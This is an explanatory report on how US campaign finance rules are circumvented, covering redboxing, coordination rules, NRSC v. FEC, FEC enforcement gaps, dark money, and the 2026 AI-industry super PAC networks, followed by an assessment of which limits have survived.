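Redboxing is common in both parties. Gabriel Foy-Sutherland, a political scientist, and Saurav Ghosh, a lawyer at the Campaign Legal Center, which campaigns for stricter rules, searched archived campaign websites from the 2022 midterms. They found 429 instances by 240 candidates in 130 House and Senate races, more than a quarter of the roughly 470 seats on the ballot, according to oppofile's *Check the (Red) Box*. Fox (2026) reported in *The not-so-secret way New Jersey candidates are sending messages to super PACs* that all four Democrats in the 2026 primary for New Jersey's 7th district had red boxes.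 NOTUS found the practice mostly among Democrats that year, but the Republican House committee also published instructions, including the Ohio counties where voters should hear about the incumbent's record.

There is better evidence that redboxing shapes super PACs' ads than that it increases their spending. Foy-Sutherland and Ghosh report that candidates who redboxed often benefited from super PAC spending "hundreds of times greater" than candidates who did not. But this is weak evidence that red boxes bring in money, because candidates in close races are the most likely to use them, and super PACs would spend heavily on those races anyway. The typical candidate without a red box is a safe incumbent or a hopeless challenger. *Three Essays on Electoral Dynamics and Campaign Strategy* (2025), a University of Chicago dissertation, studied red boxes, shared footage and shared consultants in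 congressional races from 2012 to 2022. It found these methods in hundreds of races and concluded that they were broadly effective in producing super PAC ads that closely mirrored the campaigns' instructions. A candidate gains a lot from this even if total spending stays the same, because the main drawback of outside money is that outsiders choose the message.

Whether redboxing is legal depends on the phrase "request or suggestion" in the coordination rule. That part of the rule has no exemption for public sources, unlike the parts on material involvement, discussions, vendors and former staff. A page listing what ads should say and where they should run looks very much like a request. The FEC holds that a request posted publicly for a general audience does not count as coordination. Ghosh replies that the law contains no such exception. Sean Cooksey, a former Republican commissioner, told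 NOTUS that redboxing "is not illegal" and defended it as free speech.

The FEC's position makes sense for an ordinary press release, since candidates must be able to tell the public what they stand for without making every sympathetic advertiser a criminal, but it makes less sense for a list of ZIP codes to target. Scott Singer, a Republican candidate in Florida, put his memo behind a thin line at the bottom of his website, where an ordinary visitor would probably never click. Five Democrats took their pages down after NOTUS asked about them, which also suggests that the pages were not meant for voters.

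### Shared footage, vendors and former staff

Campaigns also post video footage, called b-roll, that super PACs can use in their ads. In March 2014 Senator Mitch McConnell's campaign in Kentucky posted more than two minutes of wordless footage of him smiling, signing papers and talking to people, set to music. Comedians mocked the video, but the practice was already common. According to Campaign Legal Center's *Voters Need to Know About New Legislation to Prevent “Redboxing” in Campaigns*, campaigns often publish b-roll alongside their written instructions.

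Using b-roll is legally riskier than following a red box, because paying to republish a campaign's material generally counts as a contribution to that campaign, even if the payer and the campaign have never been in contact. In 2010 American Crossroads, a super PAC, ran an ad with clips from the campaign videos of Rob Portman, a Republican Senate candidate in Ohio. The FEC's lawyers thought this broke the republication rule, but the commissioners split evenly, which ended the case. Super PACs could reasonably conclude that short clips were safe.

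Consultants can carry information that a campaign would not want to publish. The test covers a firm that has done any of nine kinds of work for the campaign, including polling and buying airtime, in the previous 120 days. The FEC set that period in its *Coordinated Communications* rules (2006), which also created the exemptions for public information and firewalls. A federal appeals court found in 2008 that the agency had not justified the 120 days. The commissioners kept the period anyway in 2010. One of them, Steven Walther, dissented, writing that they still lacked the data to defend it. A strategist can therefore help plan a campaign in the spring and work for its super PAC in the autumn. If a vendor or former employee passes on information, the candidate is not responsible for the resulting contribution unless the campaign also took part, for example by requesting the ad.

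An outside group and a campaign may legally share a vendor, but the vendor may not use the campaign's information in its work for the group or pass it on. Outsiders can usually see only that the two share firms or staff. In 2018 Giffords, a gun-control group, filed complaints with the FEC alleging that the National Rifle Association (NRA) and several Republican campaigns, including Donald Trump's in 2016, had bought advertising through closely linked firms, with some of the same employees placing ads for both. The NRA denied breaking the law. Emails might have settled the question, but the FEC can investigate only if four commissioners vote to, and more than two years later the complaints were still unresolved.

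A candidate's former staff often run the super PAC that supports them. Veterans of Mitt Romney's 2008 presidential campaign founded Restore Our Future, which spent about $142 million to support him in 2012. They had left his campaign long before the 120-day period covered by the coordination rules, and they needed little inside information to know what he wanted.

### Super PACs for one candidate

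Restore Our Future and Fight for Kentucky, which received Musk's $10 million, each existed to elect one candidate. Donors to a single-candidate super PAC can be sure whom their money will help, unlike donors to a broad group such as American Crossroads. The candidate can be sure too, and may legally appear at the super PAC's fundraising events as long as he does not personally ask for unlimited sums.

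The coordination rules also apply only to candidates, so a politician who has not yet declared has more freedom to work with a super PAC. Jeb Bush helped the super PAC Right to Rise raise most of its first $103 million before he formally entered the 2016 presidential race in June 2015. His critics argued that he had been a candidate all along.

Ron DeSantis went further in 2023 by leaving much of the work of a presidential campaign to a super PAC called Never Back Down. It received $82.5 million that he had raised for a state political committee in Florida. It hired organisers to knock on doors in the early states and ran bus tours on which he appeared as a guest. Before the first Republican debate, a consulting firm that worked for the super PAC posted its research and advice on its public website, where DeSantis could read it. This was redboxing in reverse, with information going from the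 super PAC to the campaign.

The arrangement between DeSantis's campaign and the super PAC Never Back Down did not work well. The two quarrelled, senior staff left the super PAC, and DeSantis withdrew after finishing a distant second in Iowa. A super PAC has difficulty managing a complicated operation when it cannot talk freely to the candidate it supports. The rules therefore still restrict how super PACs and candidates work together, even if they do not limit the amount of money spent.

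### Canvassing after 2024

In March 2024 the FEC removed much of that disadvantage for door-to-door canvassing. Texas Majority PAC, a Democratic group, planned to pay canvassers whose scripts might urge a vote for federal candidates, and to consult those candidates about the work. It had asked the FEC whether consulting them would make its spending a contribution.

The FEC's *Advisory Opinion 2024-01* (2024) concluded that a group could coordinate its door-to-door canvassing with candidates without limit, because neither of two rules on coordination covered it. The first rule applies to advertising in broadcasts, newspapers, mass mailings and "general public political advertising", which the FEC takes to mean paying for access to an audience that someone else has built. The FEC decided that canvassers' scripts and leaflets were not advertising of that kind, because canvassers visit voters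 whom the group itself has chosen. The second rule applies to other coordinated spending, but the FEC reads it as excluding spending on communications, which include doorstep conversations.

The opinion kept one restriction. The answers voters give canvassers are valuable data, so if the group provides them to a campaign for less than the market price, the difference is a contribution.

Anyone may rely on an advisory opinion if their plans match the requester's in all important respects, so the answer to one Texas group applied nationwide. Democrats had asked for the opinion, but its best-known beneficiary was Musk's America PAC, which canvassed for Trump in the 2024 swing states.

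The Campaign Legal Center sued in May 2026 to have the opinion set aside. Its *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) argues that the statute treats any coordinated expenditure as a contribution, whatever the medium, and that an agency cannot create a category of spending that is both coordinated and unlimited. That seems the more natural reading. The complaint also points out that nobody can measure the opinion's effect. Some groups report their canvassing costs but not which candidates they worked with, and some that keep their donors secret reportedly disclose nothing.

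### NRSC v. FEC

Unlike super PACs, political parties could consult their candidates openly, but federal law capped what they could spend in coordination with them. In 2026 a national party committee could spend between $65,300 and $130,600 in coordination with a House candidate, and between $130,600 and about $4.1 million with a Senate candidate, depending on the state. The Supreme Court struck down these caps on 30 June 2026 by six votes to three.

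Until then, the caps had rested on the anti-circumvention rationale, under which Congress may restrict something harmless in itself if people would otherwise use it to get around a valid limit. *Buckley* had relied on this rationale to uphold the cap on a donor's total gifts. In 2001 the Court used it again to uphold the party caps, reasoning that a donor who had reached the limit for a candidate could give to the party, which would spend the money as the candidate wished.

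Writing for the Supreme Court's majority in *National Republican Senatorial Committee v. Federal Election Commission* (2026), Justice Brett Kavanaugh accepted that preventing circumvention is a legitimate aim but held that the caps were unnecessary for it. He reasoned that the only corruption Congress may target is the exchange of money for official acts, and that a gift to a party is a step removed from that because the party decides how to spend it. The law already limits direct gifts, requires disclosure, and counts a gift to a party as a gift to a candidate if the donor directs it there (earmarking). The majority concluded that a fourth protection restricted too much speech for too little benefit. The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) traces this reasoning to Justice Clarence Thomas's dissent in the 2001 case.

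Justice Elena Kagan's dissent gives the example of an imaginary presidential candidate, John Smith, who forms a joint fundraising committee with his national party and its 50 state parties. One donor may write the committee a single cheque for $551,300: $7,000 for Smith's campaign, $44,300 for the national party and $10,000 for each state party. The state parties can then send their shares to the national party without limit, and have often done so within a day or two. Before the ruling, the national party could use very little of this money to pay Smith's bills. Now it can pay for his advertising, pollster and rent. The donor has in effect given Smith almost 80 times the legal limit, but the earmarking rule does not apply because the donor never told anyone to direct the money to him.

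The dissent is more convincing on how the money moves. The majority answers that the Court rejected a similar scenario in *McCutcheon*, but that scenario involved a donor who illegally directed the money, which Kagan's donor does not need to do. The plaintiffs' own conduct also supports her. Campaigns made ads themselves and sent the invoice to the party, which replied, "Received. Will process."

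The majority's best evidence is that most states let parties coordinate with their candidates more or less freely, and the lower court had found no evidence of corruption as a result. This is weaker than it sounds, because people who trade money for votes try to hide it. But the Court presumes against limits on speech, and the government sided with the challengers, leaving only the Democratic party committees and a Court-appointed lawyer to defend the caps on coordinated party spending. The majority also argued that the caps had helped super PACs overtake the parties. Kagan replied that anyone worried about super PACs might start by revisiting the rulings that created them.

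The decision leaves the coordination rules for super PACs and other outside groups in place, but it makes all rules against workarounds harder to defend. A legislature that wants to close a workaround must now expect a court to ask whether the existing rules would be enough if properly enforced.

Lawyers who advise donors disagree somewhat about how much money will return to the parties. Covington (2026) expects a substantial shift, in which joint fundraising committees grow and super PACs become relatively less important. Advertising prices could speed up that shift. Television stations must sell airtime to candidates at their lowest rate, while super PACs pay more. The Federal Communications Commission has said that parties' coordinated ads also qualify for the low rate, but the government's lawyers argued the opposite in the Supreme Court, so the question is unsettled. Covington also expects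 challenges to the limits on what parties may give to candidates and what individuals may give to parties.

In *NRSC v. FEC*, a note from the law firm Skadden, Hong, Ricciardelli and colleagues (2026) say it is overblown to suggest that the ruling will end or seriously reduce gifts to super PACs. Parties still cannot take corporate money, and individuals' gifts to them are still limited. The figures support Skadden's view for the largest donors. The $551,300 cheque Kagan describes is about 5 percent of what Musk gave Fight for Kentucky, and Musk would still have needed a super PAC for the rest.

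The 2026 campaign shows little sign of a shift, since outside groups still dominated Senate advertising in Texas more than two months after the ruling. But the ruling came four months before the election, when super PACs had already raised much of their money, so 2028 will be a better test.

### The enforcer

The majority in *NRSC* relied on the earmarking and disclosure rules, both of which the FEC enforces. The FEC has six seats, no more than three of which may go to one party, and four commissioners must agree before it can open an investigation or impose a penalty. Congress chose this structure so that the party in power could not use the agency against its opponents. As a result, three commissioners from one party can block any case.

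Tied votes became much more common as the parties came to disagree about the law itself. When Ann Ravel, a Democratic commissioner, left in 2017, she published a report finding that commissioners had tied on about 3 percent of substantive enforcement votes in 2006 and 30 percent in 2016. Over the same decade, annual fines fell from about $5.5 million to under $600,000. Ravel had been on the losing side of many of those ties, and some of her Republican colleagues regarded a tie as the proper outcome when the law was unclear. Whatever the reason for a tie, it means no penalty, and other super PACs can copy the conduct.

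Cases also end long after the elections they concern. In 2019, three years after Bush left the race, the FEC fined Right to Rise $390,000 for soliciting an illegal gift from a foreign-owned company in 2015. The fine was less than a third of the $1.3 million gift. In the NRA case, a federal judge ruled in September 2021, almost three years after the complaints, that the FEC's delay was unlawful. If the agency still fails to act after such a ruling, the person who complained can sue the alleged offender directly, but few people are able to spend years reaching that stage.

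The FEC lost its quorum in the spring of 2025, after President Trump fired Ellen Weintraub, a long-serving Democratic commissioner, and two Republicans resigned. Another Republican's departure later that year left only two Democrats, according to *FEC on the Cusp of Regaining Quorum as Senate Prepares to Vote* (Greenwood, 2026). Staff continued to publish financial reports and flag errors in them, but the commission could not approve enforcement actions or issue advisory opinions throughout the midterm campaign. More than 300 enforcement matters piled up, and about a third are close to the five-year deadline for seeking penalties.

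The Supreme Court decided *NRSC* during this period. Defenders of the party caps had argued that earmarking violations are almost impossible to prove. The majority answered that weak enforcement was a matter of resources and priorities for the executive branch, not a reason to restrict speech. That may be right as constitutional law, but on the day of the ruling, the agency responsible for the rules the majority relied on could not open a case.

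The Senate was due to vote on 7 December 2026 on two Republican nominees, Ashley Stow and Andrew Woodson, who would bring the commission to four members. Issue One welcomed the return of "a referee" in *Federal Election Commission Back in Business After 19 Months* (2026). But any one of the four commissioners could block a case, because every decision to investigate or penalise would need all four votes.

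## How nonprofits, shell companies and linked committees hide donors

The majority in *Citizens United* reasoned that disclosure would let voters see who was paying for a message and judge it accordingly. A super PAC must report the name, address, occupation and employer of anyone who gives it more than $200 in a year. But it reports donors on a fixed calendar, so weeks or months can pass between an advertisement and the report listing who paid for it. It also has to name only its direct donors, even if they got the money from someone else. Political spending whose original source the public cannot identify is usually called dark money.

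### Nonprofits that give in their own name

Most dark money passes through nonprofits, usually "social welfare" groups organised under section 501(c)(4) of the tax code. A donor gives to the nonprofit, the nonprofit gives to a super PAC, and the super PAC publicly reports the nonprofit's name and address and the date and amount of its gift. The donor's name is not made public, and since 2020 the nonprofit has not had to disclose it even to the Internal Revenue Service (IRS).

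This is lawful within limits. Politics may not be the nonprofit's primary activity, which in practice usually means keeping political spending under half of the total, according to Transformer's *Anthropic's donations can't be used to influence elections*. A donor also may not give money on the understanding that the nonprofit will pass it to a particular super PAC, because federal law bans contributions made in another person's name. But the understanding need not be written down, and an outsider who sees only the filing cannot detect it.

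Nonprofits can also buy advertising themselves. If a group avoids the magic words, it generally only has to tell the IRS once a year how much it raised in total, NOTUS reported. However, it must report to the FEC any television ads that name a candidate close to an election. Two nonprofits were the biggest early advertisers of the 2026 cycle, according to Axios' *Where Senate Republican allies are spending big in 2026*. One Nation, which is close to the Senate Republican leadership, had spent more than $24 million, and American Action Network, its House counterpart, had spent nearly $21 million. The public does not know whose money they spent.

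### Shell companies and straw donors

Donors can also give through a company they set up. W Spann LLC was formed in March 2011, gave $1 million to the pro-Romney super PAC Restore Our Future in April, and dissolved in July. The super PAC's report, filed a few weeks later, listed the company's name and a New York address. Edward Conard, a former colleague of Romney's at the investment firm Bain Capital, came forward as the donor only after reporters began asking about the company.

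Since *Citizens United*, a real business may give its own money to a super PAC, but a gift from a company that exists only to pass along its owner's money looks like an illegal contribution in another's name. In 2016, the FEC's commissioners split three to three on the Spann case and several like it, which ended the cases. The Republican commissioners wrote that deliberately using a company to hide a donor would break the law, but that earlier donors had not had fair notice.

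The method is still in use despite that warning. In an opinion column about a Kentucky super PAC, Mohapatra (2026) complained of elections funded by "72-hour old ghost corporations" and argued that the people behind them see a possible fine as a small price for staying anonymous until the vote.

A straw donor gives someone else's money under his own name, which is always illegal. Ryan Salame, an executive at the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, gave more than $24 million to Republican candidates and groups in the 2022 cycle. The FEC filings identified him correctly, but the money came from a trading firm that belonged to FTX's founder, Sam Bankman-Fried. Salame pleaded guilty to conspiring to make unlawful contributions and to a separate banking offence, and in 2024 a judge sentenced him to seven and a half years in prison. Nothing in the filings would have exposed him, but prosecutors had an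 unusual advantage because FTX had gone bankrupt and they could read its records.

### Late committees and friendlier names

Some super PACs hide their donors until after an election by starting late. In 2026 the last report due before the general election covered activity up to 14 October. The next one, for 15 October to 23 November, was due on 3 December, a month after the vote. A super PAC that first raised and spent money on 15 October had to report large advertising purchases within a day or two, so voters could see its name, the amount and the candidate, but it did not have to name its donors until 3 December.

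Cook (2026) pointed out in *Pop-Up Super PACs with Undisclosed Donors Spent Millions Days Before Midterms* that the practice is legal. It grew sharply in 2026. Both parties used it, and Republican-linked groups spent about twice as much as Democratic ones, according to a CNBC report quoted in Political Wire's *'Pop-Up' Super PACs Spend Record Sums* (2026).

The December reports do not always reveal who funded a late super PAC, because its money can come from a nonprofit. A group of Democratic super PACs that spent heavily at the end of the campaign received at least $26 million from a nonprofit formed weeks earlier. A watchdog group has filed a federal complaint, according to a New York Times report on the nonprofit quoted in Political Wire's *New Democratic Dark-Money Group Draws Scrutiny* (2026). After the 3 December filings, the Times could identify many late manoeuvres but not all the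 donors behind them, according to Political Wire's *Dark Money and Sly Tricks Were Everywhere* (2026).

Super PACs may also give each other unlimited money, so a group with an unpopular name can pay for advertising under a different one. Before the March 2026 primaries in Illinois, three new super PACs appeared: Elect Chicago Women, Affordable Chicago Now and Chicago Progressive Partnership. After the vote, their reports showed that the first two had taken money from United Democracy Project, the super PAC of the pro-Israel lobby AIPAC. The Intercept's *Who's Spending in Your Congressional Election?* (2026) reports that Elect Chicago Women had then passed $1 million to Chicago Progressive Partnership, which promoted one pro-Palestinian candidate in an apparent attempt to draw votes from another. Journalists had already suspected AIPAC because the new groups used some of its vendors, but they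 could not prove its involvement until after the vote.

Lead Left PAC is a clearer example because a single filing shows who funded it in May 2026. It spent $3.14 million on independent expenditures that month. Its *Report of Receipts and Disbursements* (2026) for May lists one contributor, Conservative Americans PAC, which gave $3.19 million in three payments. The treasurer signed the report on 20 June, so people who voted in May could not have seen it.

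Super PACs can lawfully transfer money to one another, and the funder's own reports in principle disclose where the money came from. But a voter has to open two or three sets of filings to trace the name in an ad to a person, and may find a nonprofit instead.

### How much money is undisclosed

The latest estimate comes from *$1.4 billion in dark money* (Legum, 2026), published on election day. Legum used FEC data to add nonprofits' gifts to super PACs to the nonprofits' own reported election spending, and found a total of $1.4 billion for the 2026 midterms. That is more than six times the 2018 total, which was therefore below about $235 million. To make the totals comparable, he stopped each count at the report filed about two weeks before election day.

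The Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute at New York University, counted about $1 billion in the 2020 presidential cycle and $1.9 billion in the 2024 cycle. Its figures are not directly comparable with Legum's because they include some advertising that groups never report to the FEC. Both series rise steeply, though, and the 2026 total could well pass the 2024 record once the final weeks and the unreported advertising are counted.

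Legum rightly calls his figure an underestimate. It leaves out all online ads and mail that avoid the magic words, and television and radio ads that avoid them and run more than 60 days before the general election. A count of nonprofits also misses shell companies and straw donors, and nobody can estimate straw donations from filings that look normal.

However, "undisclosed" covers some money whose source is fairly obvious, such as a party-aligned nonprofit's gift to an allied super PAC. The growth also partly reflects a general rise in outside spending. The $1.4 billion equals a little over a third of the independent spending on 2026 House and Senate races, though the two totals do not measure quite the same thing.

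Many very large donors give openly. By Legum's count, Musk gave $436 million under his own name in the 2026 cycle, more than the ten largest known donors of 2018 combined. Anonymity seems to matter most to donors whose names would hurt the message or their business.

### The two AI networks

Both sides of the 2026 fight over AI policy had reason to worry about that, because polls found distrust of AI among voters in both parties. Leading the Future, a super PAC, wants light regulation and a single federal standard, while Public First Action, a 501(c)(4), wants stricter safeguards. In *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs*, a Bellingcat investigation, Koltai (2026) examined more than 300 online video campaigns and found that the two networks work in much the same way. Each pays for ads through one super PAC aimed at Democrats and another aimed at Republicans.

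Leading the Future's Democratic arm, Think Big, praised a Utah candidate for having "fought back against MAGA", while its Republican arm, American Mission, called a Texas candidate a "MAGA warrior". On the other side, Jobs and Democracy PAC ran ads supporting a Democrat in Texas, and Defending Our Values PAC ran ads supporting a Republican there. None of these ads mentioned AI.

| Super PAC | Aimed at | Money from its parent group | Who funds the parent group |
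|---|---|---|---|
| Think Big | Democrats | $24.5 million of $25.0 million | Named individuals |
| American Mission | Republicans | $20 million of about $20.3 million | Named individuals |
| Jobs and Democracy | Democrats | $15.4 million of $20.7 million | Mostly unnamed; Anthropic is the one known donor |
| Defending Our Values | Republicans | $7.9 million of $8.4 million | Mostly unnamed; Anthropic is the one known donor |

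The totals for Think Big run to 14 October and come from *Think Big* (2026), part of a tracker that Transformer, a publication covering AI policy, built from FEC filings. The totals for Public First's two arms run to 30 September and come from Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* (2026) and *Defending Our Values PAC* (2026). They match Koltai's figures for the transfers from Public First Action.

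A voter can trace the money behind a Think Big ad in two steps. Think Big's report lists Leading the Future as a donor, and Leading the Future's report lists its own donors. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, the founders of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna gave $12.5 million each. Perplex AI, a company related to the AI search firm Perplexity, gave $100,000.

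Koltai puts the network's funding at $125 million, and Campaign Legal Center's *Complaint* (2026) to the FEC gives nearly the same figure. That figure appears too high. The complaint lists $50 million from Andreessen Horowitz and $50 million from its two founders, which is almost certainly the same money counted twice. Leading the Future (2026) reported receiving $50.3 million in 2025. It raised another $25 million in the first quarter of 2026, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026), for a total of about $75 million. The same article reports that the network announced it had raised more than $140 million. The difference could be pledges or money held by the network's own nonprofit, Build American AI, but outsiders cannot check.

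The same search on a Jobs and Democracy ad usually ends after one step, at Public First Action. Anthropic (2026), which makes the Claude models, has said that it gave the group $40 million in two equal gifts, and that the money may not be used to influence the election of any candidate. Anthropic is the only donor to Public First Action that the public can name, and by its own account it did not pay for the ads. The restriction became public only when Transformer asked the company about the ban on political contributions by government contractors. Until then, many news outlets had assumed that the first gift would fund super PACs.

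Through September, Public First Action passed about $24.3 million to its three super PACs (the third, Public First PAC, works with both parties). Someone other than Anthropic gave that money. The group had raised more than $80 million by June, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026), when Anthropic had given only $20 million. If the nonprofit alone raised the $80 million, other donors had given about $60 million.

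Anthropic's gifts could still have helped the electoral work indirectly. Nonprofits' political spending is limited, so every dollar Public First Action spends on public education lets it spend nearly another dollar on elections. Educational advertising can also come close to campaigning. Public First Action ran ads saying "New Jersey needs leaders like Congressman Josh Gottheimer" and asking viewers to call him about AI safeguards, the same formula issue ads used in the 1990s.

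Public First PAC is more open about its donors. Its money came largely from named people, many of them Anthropic staff, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave $1 million. In the second quarter it passed $3.3 million to Jobs and Democracy, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026).

Leading the Future's network discloses its super PACs' donors better, but parts of it are also opaque. Build American AI, which runs issue campaigns, does not name its donors. However, Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them* found in the spring that it was not sending money to super PACs, as Public First Action was. Another committee, Building the Future, began advertising only in mid-October, according to Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*. It spent $2.51 million supporting Darline Graham, a Republican running for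 the Senate in South Carolina, and its figures to 30 September showed no money raised, according to Transformer.

The Campaign Legal Center also alleges that the network hides where its money goes. By the end of April, 96.8 percent of Think Big's spending and 94.4 percent of American Mission's had gone to two companies that registered on the same day in October 2025 and listed mail centres in Nevada as their addresses. The center argues that these companies are clearing houses, and that the super PACs broke the law by not reporting the firms that actually made and placed the ads. If the center is right, the super PACs evaded the rules by hiding payees rather than donors. The FEC had no quorum when the complaint arrived in May, so nobody has ruled on it.

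The networks took opposite sides in the Democratic primary for New York's 12th district, where Alex Bores, a state legislator who had co-written an AI safety law, was running for Congress. They spent $21.3 million supporting or opposing him, out of $50.7 million on all the primaries, according to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026). Think Big paid for the opposition and Jobs and Democracy for most of the support, so voters could trace the attack ads to four people but most of the supportive ads only to a nonprofit.

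Transformer thought this odd for a group that puts accountability and transparency at the top of its AI agenda. A spokesman, Anthony Rivera-Rodriguez, told The Intercept that Public First Action makes every disclosure the law requires, does not intend to name its other donors, and would welcome a broader conversation about transparency that started with the technology companies' spending. Michael Cohen, an AI researcher who openly gave $500,000 to one of the super PACs, correctly told Transformer that using a nonprofit this way "seems pretty standard".

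### The case for donor privacy

People who defend these arrangements think the public has no right to know donors' names. They rely mainly on *NAACP v. Alabama* (1958). Alabama was trying to expel the civil rights organisation and demanded a list of its members in the state. The NAACP showed that members identified in the past had lost jobs and faced threats of violence. The Supreme Court unanimously ruled that the state could not have the list, because fear of reprisals would stop people from joining.

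The Court extended this in *Americans for Prosperity Foundation v. Bonta* (2021). California required charities to give the state attorney general a confidential form naming their largest donors. The state had accidentally published nearly 2,000 of these forms online, and the groups that sued had evidence of threats against their supporters. The justices voted six to three to strike the rule down for every charity, including those whose donors faced no danger. The majority found that California collected the names from tens of thousands of charities but hardly ever used them to start an investigation. Justice Sonia Sotomayor, dissenting, would have protected only the groups that could show a real risk.

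Neither case was about election advertising. *Buckley* upheld disclosure of campaign donors because voters have an interest in knowing who funds a candidate, but it exempted groups that can show a reasonable probability that disclosure would lead to harassment. In 1982 the Court gave that exemption to the Socialist Workers Party in Ohio. But *Bonta* requires the government to fit a disclosure rule closely to its purpose, and opponents now use the decision against state laws that make political groups name the original source of their money.

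The privacy argument is stronger for some donors than for others. An engineer at an AI company who funds a campaign against her employer's lobbying could put her job at risk. A venture capitalist or a large company mostly faces criticism, which Andreessen, Horowitz and the Brockmans have accepted. Some employees also give openly despite the risk, including Todor Markov, who works at Meta's AI laboratory and gave $50,000 to each of Public First's two party arms. The public cannot tell whether the unnamed donors behind the $24.3 million are employees with more to fear than Markov or investors with a stake in how the government regulates AI.

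## Which campaign finance rules held up

Most of the methods described so far get around limits on contributions. Campaign finance law also includes bans, disclosure requirements, subsidies and spending caps, and some of these have done much better on the three tests of survival in court, displacement and timely enforcement.

### Limits on gifts to candidates

Courts have upheld limits on contributions to candidates since *Buckley*, unless a state set them very low. In 2006 the Supreme Court struck down Vermont's limits, which allowed as little as $200 per two-year cycle, and in 2021 a federal appeals court struck down Alaska's $500 limit. Routine enforcement also works fairly well. Campaigns report their larger donors by name, FEC staff write to campaigns that have accepted too much, and those campaigns usually refund the excess without a vote by the commissioners. People still dispute whether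 the money reaches the race by other routes.

In *Campaign Finance and Political Polarization* (2015), La Raja and Schaffner compared states that limit how much political parties can raise or give with states that do not. They measured independent spending in legislative races per dollar of ordinary contributions, using 20 states with good records from roughly 2006 to 2012. The four states that let parties raise and give money freely (Iowa, Missouri, North Carolina and Texas) had very little independent spending, even though three of them had close fights for control of the legislature. In the states that limited parties, issue groups alone spent more than 6 cents per dollar of contributions. That was 36 percent of the independent spending in those states, which implies a total of about 17 cents per dollar.

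Donors also responded to limits on candidates by giving more to parties. In states that limited gifts to candidates but not to parties, the number and value of donations to parties were on average 57 percent higher. This supports the hydraulic claim that limits redirect money, but not that the money goes to less accountable groups, because parties have to answer to voters.

The comparison has several weaknesses. California and Ohio both limited gifts to parties and still had little or no independent spending. Independent spending was high in Arizona, Maine and Minnesota, which give public money to candidates who agree to cap their own spending, so those caps may matter more than the party limits. The measure is also biased towards finding displacement. If a limit cuts contributions from $100 to $80 while outsiders still spend $10, the ratio rises from 10 to 12.5 cents per dollar contributed,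 although no money has moved. Finally, the paper compares different states instead of following the same states before and after a change in the law.

Companies gave heavily to the national parties' soft-money accounts until Congress closed them in 2002, but La Raja and Schaffner did not find them giving similar amounts to independent groups afterwards. They attribute this to fear of publicity. In 2010 the retailer Target gave $100,000 to a business group supporting a Republican candidate for governor of Minnesota who also opposed same-sex marriage, and it apologised to its employees after calls for a boycott. Companies that want access to officials seem to have responded to the soft-money ban by spending less on parties rather than looking for a way around it. This may be changing, since Public Citizen found record corporate spending in the 2026 cycle.

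A second test came in 2010, when *Citizens United* ended bans on independent spending by corporations in nearly half the states. If the money had already been getting through by other routes, lifting the bans should have changed little. Klumpp, Mialon and Williams (2016), in *The Business of American Democracy*, compared state House races in those states with races elsewhere and found that Republicans' chances of winning rose by about 4 percentage points. But the states with bans may have been moving towards the Republicans for other reasons. La Raja and Schaffner (2014) studied about four decades of state elections and found that such bans made little difference to who won.

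### Maine's cap on gifts to super PACs

Maine tried to close the largest route around campaign finance rules with its 2024 cap on gifts to super PACs. Nobody could give a political committee more than $5,000 a year for independent spending on state and local candidates, and committees could not use contributions above that amount for such spending. The law also required disclosure of each contributor's total, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Maine.

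Two committees sued, and in July 2025 Magistrate Judge Karen Wolf permanently blocked Maine's cap on super PAC contributions. Like the judges in *SpeechNow*, she thought *Citizens United* settled the matter. She also ruled against the disclosure requirements (Palanza, 2025, *Federal Judge Blocks Maine's New Limits on Super PAC Contributions*).

The Supreme Court has never ruled on caps on gifts to super PACs. Equal Citizens (2025), a group that campaigned for Maine's cap, points out that the rulings against similar caps came from lower courts. A politician can trade a favour for a gift to a super PAC as easily as for a gift to his campaign. In 2015 federal prosecutors accused Senator Robert Menendez of New Jersey of doing this over $600,000 that a Florida eye doctor had given to a super PAC. The judge rejected the argument that *Citizens United* required him to dismiss the charges, although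 he later acquitted Menendez on those counts for lack of evidence. Supporters of a cap can cite the case to show that gifts to super PACs can be part of a corrupt trade, and opponents can cite it to show that such a trade can be prosecuted without a cap.

A federal appeals court in Boston heard the case on 29 July 2026 (Miller, 2026, *Federal appeals court hears arguments over Maine limits on super PACs*). No ruling had been reported by early December. A decision for Maine would conflict with *SpeechNow*, and the Supreme Court would then probably take up the question. So far the cap has failed the first test. It has never applied to a general election for state office, so nobody knows where the money would have gone.

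### The ban on foreign money

Congress barred agents of foreign governments from giving to candidates in 1966 and extended the ban in 1974 to all foreigners except permanent residents. Foreign donors then gave soft money to parties instead. A Senate committee found that some had in effect bought access to officials in the 1996 cycle. In 2002, Congress expanded the ban to cover independent spending and gifts to parties.

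The ban therefore covers conduct that the First Amendment protects for citizens. The main challenge came from two people on temporary work visas, a Canadian lawyer in New York who wanted to hand out flyers for Barack Obama in Central Park and a medical resident who wanted to give to Republicans. In *Bluman v. Federal Election Commission* (2011), the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia rejected their claim in an opinion by Brett Kavanaugh, then an appeals judge. He assumed that the ban had to pass the strictest constitutional test. Earlier cases let governments exclude foreigners from voting, juries, police work and teaching in public schools because these are part of self-government. He reasoned that paying to influence an election is at least as close to self-government as teaching is. The government could therefore justify the ban by its interest in keeping foreigners out of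 the process, without proving corruption.

The Supreme Court affirmed the decision without an opinion. Campaign Legal Center welcomed the result in *Supreme Court Upholds Ban on Campaign Contributions and Independent Expenditures*, but noted a "serious doctrinal inconsistency" with *Citizens United*, which held that the government may not restrict spending based on who the speaker is. The inconsistency has not weakened the ban so far.

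The ban on foreign spending has large gaps. Kavanaugh read it as covering only express advocacy and its close equivalents, so foreigners may pay for other political advertising. Martin (2026) argues that a foreign oligarch can therefore fund online political ads that Americans have no way of recognising as his. The Internet Research Agency, a Russian company, spent about $100,000 on Facebook ads around the 2016 election, and most of them pushed divisive issues without naming a candidate.

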